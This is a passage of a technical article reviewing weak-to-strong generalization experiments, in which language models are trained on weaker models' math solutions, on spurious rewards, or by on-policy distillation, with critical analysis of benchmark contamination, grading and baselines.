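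The teacher found this sum but wrote that 5¹⁰ ends in 0, and so answered 0. The untrained student gave each number three choices whatever the length of the sequence, wrote a few lines of Python and answered 9. The student trained on the teacher's solutions answered 5, and Yuan and colleagues describe it as keeping the teacher's structure while correcting its calculation errors. It did get 5¹⁰ right, but it also allowed only n choices per number, leaving out the case where a number never appears, and so added up 1¹⁰ + 2¹⁰ + … + 10¹⁰. That sum also ends in 5, because it differs from the correct one only in having 1¹⁰ instead of 11¹⁰, and both end in 1.

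The teacher thus used the right method but got the wrong answer. The student reached the right answer by a wrong method, which a program that checks only final answers counts as a success. One example can't establish how often such luck occurs, but this one was chosen to illustrate improved reasoning.

### Random rewards

Qwen2.5-Math-7B is also an unusual student because its MATH score rises after training that contains no information about which answers are right. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained it with GRPO and varied only the reward rule. The model solved 49.4% of MATH-500 before training.

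| Reward given to | Gain on MATH-500 |
|---|---|
| Correct answers | 29.1 points |
| Answers that match a chosen wrong answer | 24.1 points |
| Solutions picked at random | 21.4 points |
| Any solution with a boxed answer | 13.8 points |

Random rewards brought the model to 70.8%. They did not work on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct or OLMo 2 7B, a model from a different developer.

*Spurious Rewards* attributes the effect to a detail of GRPO. The algorithm limits how far an update can change the probability of a token, typically to 20% up or down. Once a token's probability has risen by more than 20%, further rewards have no effect on it, but penalties still do. A token with a probability of 0.05 can easily cross its limit of 0.06, while a token with a probability of 0.9 can never cross its limit, which would be 1.08. Under random rewards, increases and decreases would otherwise cancel out, so this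 asymmetry slowly favors tokens the model was already likely to write.

One such habit of Qwen2.5-Math-7B is to reason by writing computer code, even though nothing runs the code. Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5*, by co-author Nathan Lambert, reports that the share of answers with code rose from about 65% before training to over 90% after training with spurious rewards, as accuracy also rose. The model can also improve without training. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, by the same group, reports that adding irrelevant text to the prompt raised its MATH-500 score by 19.4% (presumably percentage points) compared with Qwen's default prompt.

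The students of Yuan and colleagues learned by supervised fine-tuning, with no rewards, so the quirk in GRPO can't explain their gains. The habit that quirk strengthened may not be relevant either, since in the example with the sets, the untrained student wrote code and the trained one wrote out its steps in words. The random-reward experiment still shows that a higher MATH score proves little about this model. The 7B student rose from 60.2% to 71.2% by copying a weaker teacher, and the same model rose from 49.4% to 70.8% with random rewards. The two studies must have tested the model differently to get such different starting scores, so their final scores are only roughly comparable. But if the untrained model's score can differ by 11 points between studies, an 11-point gain over one of those baselines is not strong evidence that the student learned to reason.

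### Test problems in Qwen2.5's training data

Another difficulty is that the students had probably seen much of the test. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave models the first part of a test problem and let them continue. One MATH-500 problem begins "For how many positive integers n > 1 is". Qwen2.5-7B completed the question exactly, with the condition that 2²⁴ is a perfect nth power, and then solved it. Llama 3.1 8B made up a different question. The table gives the share of problems that each model completed word for word from the first 60% of the text.

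| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 21.2% | 3.8% |
| AMC (83 problems) | 42.2% | 33.7% | 0.0% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 13.3% | 0.0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Minerva | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| LiveMathBench (May 2025) | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Qwen2.5-Math-7B also answered 53.6% of the MATH-500 problems correctly when given only 60% of each question. On LiveMathBench, a set of newer problems, this fell to 2.0%. The pattern is hard to explain unless many of the MATH and AMC problems were in the model's pretraining data. A model that can recite a question might have been able to solve it without having seen it before, but the recitation makes its score a poor measure of reasoning.

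Wu and colleagues argue that random rewards work by bringing out these memorised answers. They repeated the training on newly generated arithmetic problems with many steps, which the model can't have seen. Correct rewards steadily improved its accuracy, random rewards gave no reliable gain, and rewarding wrong answers quickly reduced accuracy. These results support their explanation but don't settle it, because novelty isn't the only difference between long arithmetic and competition mathematics.

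Later papers disagree about the cause. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) examines Qwen2.5's internals and argues that spurious rewards switch the model from reasoning to recalling memorised answers. It treats questions as leaked if the model got them wrong before training and right afterwards, but this rule would also include questions on which the model had only improved its format. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) used training problems from sources not listed for Qwen2.5-Math. It attributes the effect of random rewards mainly to entropy, or how evenly the model spreads probability over possible tokens. However, clean training problems don't rule out recall on the test itself, and both mechanisms could be at work.

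Wu and colleagues also found that Qwen's official chat template, which wraps the question in markers for the user's and the model's turns, substantially lowered the MATH-500 scores of the untrained base models. Much of the apparent gain from reinforcement learning came from the model getting used to the template, and training mostly brought the score back to what the untrained model achieved without one. Yuan and colleagues used a chat template for their stronger models and don't report untrained scores without it or with worked examples in the prompt. Their baselines of about 60% may therefore understate what the students could already do. If so, a better prompt would shrink the gain from the 1.5B teacher and increase the loss from the 0.5B teacher.

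Minerva partly avoids the problem of leaked questions, since Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete just one of its 272 problems. Trained on all of the 1.5B teacher's solutions, the 7B student went from 37 correct answers to 102. Recall can't explain a gain that large, but format can, given how badly the untrained model did on GPQA. The 14B and 32B students started from a more normal 77 and 79 correct answers and gained 12 and 22, or about 1.5 and 2.8 standard errors. Wu and colleagues did not test these two models for exposure, but the 32B student's gain is the study's best evidence that copying a less accurate teacher improved a student on problems it had not memorised.

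Comparing teachers of the same student is safer than comparing the trained student with the untrained one, because the student's exposure to the test is the same each time and any training teaches it to present an answer. Learning the answer format alone wouldn't make the 7B student score 19 points higher on MATH-500 with the 1.5B teacher than with the 0.5B one, or 17 points higher with only the 0.5B teacher's correct solutions than with all of them, so the quality of the solutions clearly mattered. How much the good solutions added to what the student could already do is much less certain. Measuring that would take a stronger baseline, new problems and students from another model family.

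## GPT-3.5 Turbo, a student that did not gain from copying

GPT-3.5 Turbo is an OpenAI chat model from a different family than the students in the earlier experiments. Somerstep, Maia Polo and colleagues (2024), in *A transfer learning framework for weak-to-strong generalization*, fine-tuned it on weaker models' solutions to GSM8K and MATH problems. The fine-tuned model never beat its score from before fine-tuning and often scored well below it. Somerstep, Ritov and colleagues (2025), in *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization*, reported the same failure on GSM8K and offered a mathematical model to explain it. Their mathematical model shows why copying a biased teacher can't produce a perfect student, but it doesn't predict that copying makes the student worse.

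### The experiments

The teachers were again Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2B, fine-tuned on gold solutions. Yang and colleagues supplied the teachers' solutions for the 2024 paper, so GPT-3.5 Turbo was trained on the same solutions as Llama 2 70B. The charts in that paper put the teachers' accuracy at roughly 30% to 60% on GSM8K and 5% to 10% on MATH.

Training used OpenAI's fine-tuning service, which doesn't give customers access to the weights. Neither paper gives the number of math examples. The 2024 paper refers to the settings from another of its experiments, which used 100 training questions. It reports a total cost of about $160 for all its work with GPT models. Three teachers, two datasets, two students and two methods make 24 training runs in mathematics alone, which is less than $7 per run, so the training sets were probably small.

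GPT-4o graded each response against the answer key, giving it 1 if both the reasoning and the final answer matched and 0 otherwise. This is stricter than checking only the final answer, because a correct answer reached through wrong steps fails. It may also fail some correct solutions. In one test problem, Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She uses 7 and sells the rest for $2 each. The answer key subtracts the 7 eggs first, then multiplies the remaining 9 by $2 to get $18. A response that values all 16 eggs at $32 and then subtracts $14 is also right, but a strict grader could fail it because its reasoning differs from the key's.

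Both papers show the math scores only in charts, and neither gives the number of test questions, so the exact size of the drop in accuracy and its standard error are unknown. But copying did not improve GPT-3.5 Turbo with any of the three teachers on either dataset.

### Why this student had little to gain

Somerstep and colleagues count weak-to-strong generalization as real only if the student performs better after training than before. Yang and colleagues mainly compared the student with its teacher, which is an easier test to pass.

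Naive fine-tuning of Llama 2 70B on GSM8K also failed by the stricter standard, because it never raised that student above its few-shot score. The two students' results are therefore more alike than the two groups' conclusions suggest.

The students differed in how much of their ability they showed before fine-tuning. Llama 2 70B had only been pretrained and did poorly without examples, so training on almost any worked solutions could help it learn to set out its steps. GPT-3.5 Turbo had already learned this in its chat training, so the teachers' solutions could bring out little more of its ability, and they still contained errors it could copy.

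This explanation is plausible, but neither paper tests it. A direct test would train the pretrained and chat versions of one model on the same solutions. A different use of the teachers' solutions raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's score, so the model had not quite reached its limit.

### Rewriting the solutions before training

In that approach, which Somerstep and colleagues call refinement, the student writes its own training data with the teacher's solutions as a guide:

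1. Choose a few of the teacher's solutions as examples, three for GSM8K or two for MATH.
2. Put them in the student's prompt, followed by another training question.
3. Have the student write a solution to that question.
4. Fine-tune the student on the solutions it has written.

The examples should show the student what kind of answer is wanted, and the student should supply the content. In another experiment, the teachers answered questions in the style of a pirate. One teacher wrote that John Wayne played Billy the Kid in *The Left Handed Gun*. After seeing other pirate answers, GPT-3.5 Turbo also answered like a pirate but correctly named Paul Newman.

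Fine-tuning on rewritten solutions raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's scores on both GSM8K and MATH. GPT-4o mini, a newer chat model, also did better with rewritten solutions than with copied ones, but it gained little over its score before fine-tuning. In the 2025 paper, Somerstep and colleagues added a ceiling for GSM8K by training GPT-3.5 Turbo on solutions written by GPT-4o, and training on rewritten solutions gave a lower score.

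"Rewriting" describes the math experiments only loosely, because the student never saw the solution it was replacing. It solved each question from scratch with examples in its prompt, as Llama 2 70B had done to produce its own training solutions. After training on all of its own solutions, Llama 2 70B scored only 0.1 to 2.1 points higher than it had with few-shot prompting.

Somerstep and colleagues compared the trained GPT-3.5 Turbo with an untrained one that had no examples in its prompt. Three examples alone might have raised the untrained model's score as much, in which case training only made the gain permanent. The grading may also have contributed, because GPT-4o checked whether the student's reasoning matched the answer key's. The teachers had learned from gold solutions, so their examples could have led the student to lay out its steps as the key does.

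The 2024 paper does report scores for a related experiment outside mathematics. GPT models wrote short biographies of 52 women in male-dominated professions and then inserted factual errors. The student trained either on the flawed biographies or on its own improved versions, and this time it could see the flawed text while improving it. After training, the student wrote its own biographies of the same women, and GPT-4o rated their accuracy from 0 to 10.

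| Student | Untrained | Trained on flawed biographies | Trained on improved biographies |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 8.97 | 7.80 | 9.03 |
| GPT-4o mini | 8.76 | 6.81 | 8.77 |

Copying lowered both scores, and rewriting brought them back to about where they had started. Some errors survived the rewriting. For example, the engineer Judith Love Cohen worked on a system that helped bring the Apollo 13 crew home. The flawed biography replaced this with the rescue of an invented ship, *Arctic Explorer 13*, and the improved version still included the ship.

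### Why a mixture of two biased sources misses the target

The 2025 model treats a language model as having several ways of answering a question, called latent concepts, and using each with some probability. The student can already answer in the right way but doesn't do so often enough, while the teacher uses the right way as often as it should but carries it out badly. The trainer sees both models' answers but never the correct ones.

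In a version of the roommates problem with numbers as answers, John has 2b + 5 roommates if Bob has b. Suppose the student uses this rule 60% of the time and otherwise overlooks the word "twice" and uses b + 5, so its answers average 1.6b + 5. Suppose also that the teacher always includes the doubling step but tends to get too small a result, so its answers average 1.7b + 5.

Somerstep and colleagues represent naive fine-tuning as a search for the function f that minimizes the average of

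w(f − s)² + (1 − w)(f − t)²

Here s is the student's earlier answer, t is the teacher's answer, and w is a weight between 0 and 1. The first term represents the student's tendency to keep its earlier answers, since real training runs are short. Setting the derivative to zero gives f = ws + (1 − w)t, so with enough data the trained student's answers are a weighted average of its own earlier answers and the teacher's. Equal weights and b = 10 give the following result.

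| | Average rule | Answer for b = 10 | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 2b + 5 | 25 | 0 |
| Student before training | 1.6b + 5 | 21 | −4 |
| Teacher | 1.7b + 5 | 22 | −3 |
| Student after training | 1.65b + 5 | 21.5 | −3.5 |

A million more examples would make the trained student's estimate of the multiplier more precise, but it would stay around 1.65 instead of moving toward 2. Statisticians call such an estimate inconsistent because it doesn't approach the true value as the data grow. Changing the weight doesn't help either, because any weighted average of 1.6 and 1.7 is at most 1.7.

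Proposition 3.1 in the 2025 paper states the general result. If e_s and e_t are the errors of the student and the teacher, the squared error after training is

w²e_s² + (1 − w)²e_t² + 2w(1 − w)e_s e_t

In the example, this is 4 + 2.25 + 6 = 12.25, or 3.5 squared. (The printed proposition has w where this formula has w², and it lacks the factor 2. It would give 13.25 here, which can't be a lower bound on an error of 12.25.)

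The corrected formula allows an exception. If the teacher overshot and averaged 2.2b + 5, a mixture of one third student and two thirds teacher would give exactly 2b + 5. But the two models' errors would have to cancel on every kind of question, and the trainer would have to find the right weight without knowing the answers. The 2024 paper uses a narrower model whose assumptions rule out such cancellation, because the two errors can't have opposite signs in this sense. That paper also considers a teacher whose mistakes scatter evenly around the right answer. Training on that teacher's answers alone converges on the right function, though it takes more data than training on correct answers. The obstacle is therefore systematic error, such as regularly overlooking a word.

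None of this predicts the fall in GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy. In the example, training improved the student's average answer from 21 to 21.5. Training does harm only if the teacher is further from the truth than the student. If the teacher's average answer were 17, the trained student's would fall to 19. The proposition rules out perfection in the limit of unlimited data, but no student in these experiments came near perfection, even with gold solutions. A simpler explanation for the measured decline is that the teachers' solutions were worse than the ones GPT-3.5 Turbo would have written itself.

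The theory came before the math tests. The abstract of an earlier workshop version, *A Statistical Framework for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Somerstep, 2024), already describes fundamental limits to naive fine-tuning but mentions only a persona experiment. Other theories start from different assumptions and predict gains from the same kind of training.

### When rewriting works in the model

Rewriting avoids the averaging. The student uses the teacher's solutions to infer which rule is wanted, then applies its own version of that rule. In the example, a teacher's answer of 22 is evidence for the rule with doubling because it is closer to 25 than to 15.

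Bayes' rule gives the size of the shift. Suppose the student expects answers to scatter around each rule's result with a standard deviation of 5. An example with answer a then multiplies the odds in favor of doubling by

exp( [(a − 15)² − (a − 25)²] / 50 )

For a = 22, this factor is about 2.2. The student starts with odds of 60 to 40, or 1.5, and three such examples raise them to about 16.5. The next table shows the same calculation for worse teachers, with b = 10 throughout.

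| Teacher's answer in all three examples | Student's probability of doubling | Average rewritten answer |
|---|---|---|
| No examples | 60% | 21.0 |
| 22 | 94% | 24.4 |
| 19 | 31% | 18.1 |
| 15 | 0.4% | 15.0 |

With the first teacher, rewriting removes most of the student's error and is unaffected by the teacher's faulty arithmetic. Somerstep and colleagues proved in 2024 that, under their assumptions, the remaining error from wrong concepts shrinks exponentially as the prompt includes more examples.

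The 2025 paper shows that when the number of examples in each prompt is fixed, some probability stays on the wrong rule however many questions the student rewrites, so rewriting is inconsistent too. With 94% of the probability on the right rule, the average stays at 24.4 whether the training set has a hundred questions or a million. This is compatible with the other result, which comes from adding examples to each prompt rather than adding prompts.

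The last two rows of the table show a more serious problem. A teacher that answers 19 or 15 looks more like someone using the wrong rule, and more examples push the student further toward that rule. The 2024 model excludes this case by assuming that the teacher's answers never resemble a wrong concept. The 2025 model allows it, and Somerstep and colleagues conclude that rewriting can then have a large bias. The case is realistic, since the Llama 2 teacher in Yang and colleagues' example answered 15.

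Somerstep and colleagues connect this limit to the gap they measured between rewriting and training on GPT-4o's solutions. The gap is evidence that rewriting left room for improvement, but it may have another cause. In the theoretical model, the student already has all the ability it needs. But GPT-4o is stronger than GPT-3.5 Turbo, so its solutions may have taught the student something new.

### A consistent procedure and why it is impractical

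The 2025 paper also describes a procedure that does converge on the right function in the model. It takes the rules from the student and the choice between them from the teacher:

1. Estimate the separate rules behind the student's answers.
2. Estimate the rules behind the teacher's answers, and how often the teacher uses each one.
3. Match each of the teacher's rules to the most similar one in the untrained models.
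4. Combine the student's rules in the proportions in which the teacher uses them.

In the roommates example, the student's answers separate into 2b + 5 and b + 5. The teacher always uses 1.7b + 5, which is closer to 2b + 5, so the procedure gives 2b + 5 a weight of 100% and answers 25, without using the teacher's arithmetic. This works only if the teacher's version of each rule is closer to its correct match than to any other. A teacher that averaged 1.4b + 5 would still cause the procedure to choose b + 5.

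Somerstep and colleagues call the procedure idealized and doubt that it would work for tasks such as mathematical reasoning. The procedure requires splitting a model's output into a known set of rules, and nobody has such a set for the ways a language model solves math problems. It could also need a lot of data. In one case they analyze, the upper bound on the error shrinks with the eighth root of the sample size, so halving the bound would take 256 times as many examples.

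They did try a simplified version on the pirate task with GPT-4o mini. A clustering algorithm sorted the student's answers into groups, and the student then trained on the group most similar to the teacher's answers. It learned the persona without losing accuracy, while copying reduced accuracy and rewriting transferred the persona only partly. But a pirate accent is easy to separate from ordinary prose, and the method assumed that the student's answers already included the desired persona. Two solutions to a math problem can look almost identical even when only one accounts for the word "twice". Yang and colleagues selected the student's own solutions by whether their final answers agreed with the teacher's. This is a cruder way of sorting solutions, but it requires no list of rules.

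## Using a weaker model without copying its solutions

In the rewriting experiments, the teacher's solutions still served as examples in the student's prompt. Three methods from 2026 use none of the teacher's text. The student writes its own solutions, and small models only supply a score for each token. The first two methods appeared in July, in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation* (Feng, Gao and colleagues) and *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation* (Yu, Xu and colleagues). The third appeared in September, in *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation* (Park, Bae and colleagues).

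On competition problems, students fine-tuned on a smaller model's solutions finished within about 3 points of that model, far above where they had started. These results support a milder version of the premise shared by all three groups, that a student trained to imitate a weaker model inherits its limits. The best of the new methods improved the same students more. But the small models had mostly learned from answer keys, and the September method needs an answer key for the student as well.

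### On-policy distillation

In supervised fine-tuning, the student learns to continue text that the teacher wrote. On a test it has to continue its own text, which may contain steps the teacher would never have taken. On-policy distillation removes this mismatch:

1. The student writes a solution to a training question.
2. A program runs the teacher on that solution and records its probabilities for the next token at each point.
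3. The update moves the student's probabilities at each point toward the teacher's.

If p(v) is the student's probability for token v and q(v) is the teacher's, the loss at each point is the sum of p(v) log[p(v)/q(v)] over the possible tokens. This quantity, the reverse Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, is zero only when p and q are identical. Plain on-policy distillation therefore still trains the student to behave exactly like its teacher. Its advantage over reinforcement learning is that the student gets feedback on every token, not just one reward for the whole solution.

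### How far copying takes the student

Yu et al. and Park et al. both used Alibaba's Qwen3-8B as the student and Qwen3-4B as the teacher. The teachers had been trained on mathematics with reinforcement learning, for 500 steps in Yu et al. and 75 in Park et al. The four tests in the first column of results are the 2024 and 2025 AIME contests and two 2025 rounds of HMMT, a competition run by Harvard and MIT students. Scores are percentages.

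| | 500-step teacher, four tests | 500-step teacher, AIME 2024 | 75-step teacher, AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student before training | 17.0 | 26.1 | 25.6 |
| Teacher | 48.8 | 62.0 | 42.5 |
| Student fine-tuned on the teacher's solutions | 45.7 | 60.2 | 45.4 |
| Student after plain on-policy distillation | 46.5 | 62.1 | 46.9 |

Fine-tuning raised the student's AIME 2024 score by 34 points with one teacher and 20 with the other, and both times the student ended up close to its teacher. With the 500-step teacher, the student scored slightly lower than the teacher on all four tests. With the 75-step teacher, it scored 2.9 points higher on AIME 2024, but that test has only 30 problems, and the teacher's score varied with a standard deviation of 1.5 points when Park and colleagues resampled its answers. They trained only on solutions with a correct final answer. Yu and colleagues don't describe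 their fine-tuning data, so their student may have learned from wrong solutions too.

Both students began far below their teachers, so these scores don't show imitation making a capable student worse. The 4B models were weak in the sense of being smaller. Park and colleagues chose a teacher that scored above the student's starting level but below what the student could reach through its own reinforcement learning.

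Only Feng and colleagues tested a student that was stronger than its teacher before training. The student, DeepSeek's reasoning model R1-Distill-7B, initially solved 56.7% of AIME 2024, and the teacher, JustRL-1.5B, solved 51.3%. Plain on-policy distillation lowered the student's score to about 50%. They did not fine-tune the student on the teacher's solutions, but Llama 2 70B similarly lost accuracy when it was fine-tuned on Gemma's solutions to GSM8K.

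### The before-and-after reward

A small model keeps many of its weaknesses after reinforcement learning. To separate what the training changed from everything else, all three methods compare the small model with its own earlier version. The reward for a possible next token v is

r(v) = log p_after(v) − log p_before(v)

Here p_before and p_after are the small model's probabilities before and after reinforcement learning, both calculated on text the student has written.

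Suppose the student is solving the roommates problem and has written "John has". It might continue with "2", the start of 2 × 10 + 5, or with "10", the start of the mistaken 10 + 5. The probabilities in this example are invented.

| Next token | Small model before | Small model after | Reward | Student before | Student's new target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "2" | 20% | 40% | +0.69 | 60% | 80% |
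| "10" | 70% | 50% | −0.34 | 35% | 17% |
| Anything else | 10% | 10% | 0 | 5% | 3% |

Even after its training, the small model gives the wrong start a higher probability than "2". A student that copied it would lower its own probability for "2" from 60% to 40%. But reinforcement learning doubled the small model's probability for "2", so the reward for that token is positive. The last column multiplies each of the student's probabilities by the ratio of "after" to "before" and rescales the results to add up to 100%. This raises the student's probability for "2" from 60% to 80%, although the small model was less accurate than the student throughout.

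There is a theoretical reason for calling the difference a reward. Suppose reinforcement learning maximizes a reward R minus β times a penalty for moving away from the starting model. At the optimum,

p_after = p_before × exp(R/β) / Z

where Z is the same for all solutions to a question. Taking logarithms gives log p_after − log p_before = R/β − log Z. For a whole solution, the difference therefore equals the original reward, apart from its scale and a constant. Adding up the differences for the individual tokens gives the difference for the solution.

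In practice, this holds only loosely. Training stops before the optimum, and both July papers list a penalty of zero for the small models they trained or borrowed from earlier work with the same settings, which makes R/β undefined. JustRL-1.5B comes from a separate project. The difference also includes every side effect of the training. On a puzzle about rotating a coloured cube, for example, the small model's answers became much shorter early in its training. Park and colleagues found that a student guided by the full difference also shortened its answers and stalled at 52.5%. When they used a checkpoint from after the shortening as the "before" version, the student reached 89.5%.

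### Transfer to students that are already ahead

Feng and colleagues used the difference directly as a reward, a method they call Direct-OPD. The student writes up to 2,048 tokens per question, and each update favors the tokens that reinforcement learning had made more likely in the small model. A penalty keeps the student close to its starting point. The small pair was R1-Distill-1.5B and JustRL-1.5B, the same model after reinforcement learning.

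| Model | AIME 2024 before | AIME 2024 after | AIME 2025 before | AIME 2025 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model, reinforcement learning | 28.5 | 51.3 | 24.0 | 37.5 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, Direct-OPD | 48.3 | 58.3 | 36.8 | 43.2 |
| R1-Distill-7B, Direct-OPD | 56.7 | 63.1 | 40.5 | 48.8 |
| Qwen3-4B, Direct-OPD | 72.5 | 77.6 | 65.6 | 68.8 |

All three students improved on both tests, including the two that had started ahead of the small model. Each score is an average over 32 attempts at each of 30 problems, so R1-Distill-7B's gain of 6.4 points on AIME 2024 amounts to about 61 more correct answers out of 960. Repeated attempts reduce the noise in the answers but don't remove the uncertainty from having so few problems. A second pair of small models, from a different project, also raised the scores of Qwen3-1.7B and R1-Distill-7B, but there the trained small model was more accurate than either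 student.

The student's accuracy depended on the training settings. Its average over the two tests was 48.8% when it could write up to 2,048 tokens during training, but 45.6% when the limit was 6,000. Feng and colleagues suggest that this is because the small models' probabilities become unreliable late in a long solution. The best penalty strength varied between pairs of models, and a higher reward did not reliably mean a more accurate student. Feng and colleagues compared these settings on the same AIME problems they used for the final results, so the scores may be somewhat too high.

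The transfer took about 4 hours on eight A100 graphics processors, not counting the small model's own training. In a separate comparison, 1,500 steps of reinforcement learning took about 160 hours on 32 processors for the 1.5B model and 320 hours for the 7B model. Training the small model and transferring the result therefore took about half as long as training the large one directly, and it also gave higher accuracy when the transfer used later small-model checkpoints.

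The transfer itself uses questions without answers, but the reinforcement learning that produced the small model rewarded correct answers, so the student learns indirectly from an answer key. Feng and colleagues don't compare the transfer with supervised fine-tuning, so their results don't show whether R1-Distill-7B would have improved or worsened by copying JustRL-1.5B's solutions.

### A target built from three models

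Yu and colleagues turn the same difference into a new set of probabilities for the student to match:

target(v) ∝ p_student,start(v) × [p_after(v) / p_before(v)]^α

With α = 1, this is the calculation in the last column of the roommates table. A smaller α keeps the target closer to the original student, and a larger α exaggerates what the small model learned. In their tests, the student did worse with a low α than with plain on-policy distillation, and a very high α reduced accuracy on most benchmarks. They used α = 1 for mathematics.

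This method, W2S-OPD, brought Qwen3-8B to 51.8% on the four competition tests. That is 6.1 points above the student fine-tuned on the 4B teacher's solutions, 5.3 above plain on-policy distillation and 3.0 above the teacher. The W2S-OPD student beat the fine-tuned one on every test, by 4.4 to 8.7 points. This is the clearest evidence in these papers that a student can gain more from a small model's training than from its solutions, although each result comes from a single training run.

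Each of the 100 training steps took 1,043 seconds on two B200 processors, compared with 868 seconds for plain on-policy distillation. The full run therefore took about 29 hours, not counting the 4B model's 500 steps of reinforcement learning. Yu and colleagues don't report a training time for supervised fine-tuning.

They also checked whether the training damaged other abilities. On IFBench, a test of following instructions, the student scored 26.3% before training, 25.9% after plain distillation and 27.0% after W2S-OPD. They attribute the drop after plain distillation to the student absorbing the small model's limitations, but a 0.4-point drop is too small to need an explanation. On GPQA's science questions, the score rose from 38.9% to 54.4% with plain distillation and 56.5% with W2S-OPD.

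Reinforcement learning on the small model depends on an answer key here too. Two other versions of the method work without that training. One uses two released models of different sizes, with Qwen3-4B as the "after" model and Qwen3-0.6B as the "before" model. It raised the student's average from 17.0% to 23.0%, though both models were less accurate than the student. With Qwen3-1.7B as the smaller model, the student reached 21.7%. The other version runs Qwen3-4B twice, once with a hint containing a correct solution and once with a hint containing a wrong one. It raised the average to 18.4%, but the supervisor needs a correct solution to each training question.

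The pair of different-sized models is thus the only version in the three papers that adds no answer key of its own. It gains 6 points, compared with 35 for the pair with reinforcement learning, so most of the larger gain depends on a training process that had access to correct answers.

### Reinforcement learning with guidance from the teacher

On-Policy Reverse Distillation (OPRD) doesn't give the student a target at all. The student goes through ordinary reinforcement learning with an answer key, and the small model's difference only changes the size of some updates. If g is the update that reinforcement learning would make to the scores of the possible next tokens, OPRD replaces it with

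g′ = g + λ(g · d)d

Here, d is the before-and-after difference, centered around zero and rescaled to length 1, and λ is usually 0.5. The formula enlarges the part of the update that lies along d and leaves the rest unchanged.

In the roommates example, suppose half of the student's attempts are right and one of these begins with "2". Ordinary reinforcement learning would raise the score of "2" by 0.20 times the learning rate and lower the score of "10" by 0.175 times the learning rate. OPRD increases these multiples to 0.30 and 0.26. If the attempt were wrong, the signs would be reversed, because the answer key determines the direction. For wrong attempts, the extra change from OPRD starts at zero and grows over the first 30 updates, because Park and colleagues found that opposing the small model at full strength from the start disrupted training. When all attempts at a question get the same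 reward, g is zero and the small model has no effect.

Section 4.1 of their paper compares OPRD with other ways of using a weaker model, including the two July methods. The table also includes two logic tasks with 200 questions each. For these tasks, they used versions of the 4B and 8B models that had only been pretrained. Scores are in per cent.

| | AIME 2024 | Knights and Knaves | String Manipulation |
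|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 42.5 | 57.5 | 32.0 |
| Student before training | 25.6 | 11.0 | 3.0 |
| Fine-tuned on the teacher's correct solutions | 45.4 | 62.5 | 38.0 |
| Reinforcement learning alone | 46.6 | 54.2 | 35.5 |
| Reinforcement learning, starting with the teacher's solutions | 60.5 | 63.4 | 38.7 |
| Direct-OPD | 35.0 | 49.2 | 29.2 |
| W2S-OPD | 53.0 | 59.5 | 35.2 |
| OPRD | 66.9 | 73.3 | 42.2 |

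OPRD scores highest throughout the table, but the results don't justify avoiding the teacher's text in general. Students fine-tuned on the teacher's correct solutions outperformed the teacher on all three tasks and beat W2S-OPD on both logic tasks. The second-best method also relies on the teacher's solutions. In that method, the teacher initially writes all the attempts rewarded in reinforcement learning, and the student gradually takes over during the first half of training.

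This comparison favors the fine-tuned student because its score comes from the finished model, while the scores for the other training methods are averages over five checkpoints between updates 30 and 150. A method that starts slowly and ends well therefore scores lower than its final model would. The averages are appropriate evidence for the claim that OPRD learns faster, but weak evidence of which method produces the best student.

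Direct-OPD may also have done badly because Park and colleagues trained it differently from the original paper. They used the paper's reward and penalty settings, but followed their own standard setup in letting the student write up to 20,480 tokens in training and making 150 updates. Feng and colleagues used a limit of 2,048 tokens and 300 updates, and had already found that longer solutions could hurt.

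The fine-tuning followed the recipe that Yuan and colleagues had used on solutions from small reasoning models. Park and colleagues sampled eight teacher solutions for each of 9,600 question slots, kept one correct solution where there was any, and trained on the resulting set three times. This baseline needs an answer key to select solutions, and OPRD needs one to train both the small model and the student. OPRD therefore tests whether a small model can speed up reinforcement learning, not whether a weak supervisor can replace correct answers.

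OPRD takes modestly more computation than reinforcement learning alone. With solutions fixed at 16,384 tokens, a training step took 1,094 seconds on four B200 processors, which was 11.9% longer, and peak memory use was 10.2% higher. Generating the student's solutions took more than half of that time. Supervised fine-tuning avoids this step because the training text already exists, though the paper doesn't report how long it took.

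### Gains from longer reasoning

Gains on the AIME are hard to interpret because Qwen3 models can either answer directly or use a "thinking" mode, in which they write a long chain of thought first. Yu and colleagues turned thinking off and measured 21.6% for the untrained Qwen3-4B on AIME 2024. Feng and colleagues, who seem to have left it on in their main experiments, measured 72.5% for the same model. Qwen3-8B's best results without thinking, 68.9% with W2S-OPD and an average of 66.9% with OPRD, are below that 72.5%, which came from a model half its size.

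Training may therefore have brought out behavior the student already had. Park and colleagues raise this possibility, noting that longer answers could trigger some of the thinking behavior even when it is nominally off. They repeated the mathematics experiment with the pretrained versions of both models, where they expected less of this effect. OPRD then averaged 24.3% over four tests, compared with 20.9% for reinforcement learning alone and 20.5% for the teacher. In the original experiment, the averages were 51.9%, 39.4% and 38.7%. OPRD's lead over reinforcement learning shrank from 12.5 points to 3.5.

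Even in the original experiment, nearly all of OPRD's lead over reinforcement learning came from the small AIME and HMMT sets. On OlympiadBench, by far the largest of the four tests, OPRD averaged 53.3% and reinforcement learning 52.5%. The Direct-OPD gain for Qwen3-4B, from 72.5% to 77.6%, is harder to explain by thinking mode, because the student already scored so highly before training.

### A teacher that judges solutions

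All of these methods need probabilities for every token from two versions of the weaker model or two prompts. A human supervisor can't provide these probabilities but can say whether a solution looks right. Wen, Qiu and colleagues used that kind of supervision in an experiment at Anthropic, described in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*. They had AI agents search for better ways to train a strong model on a weak model's judgements, then tested the resulting methods on mathematics.

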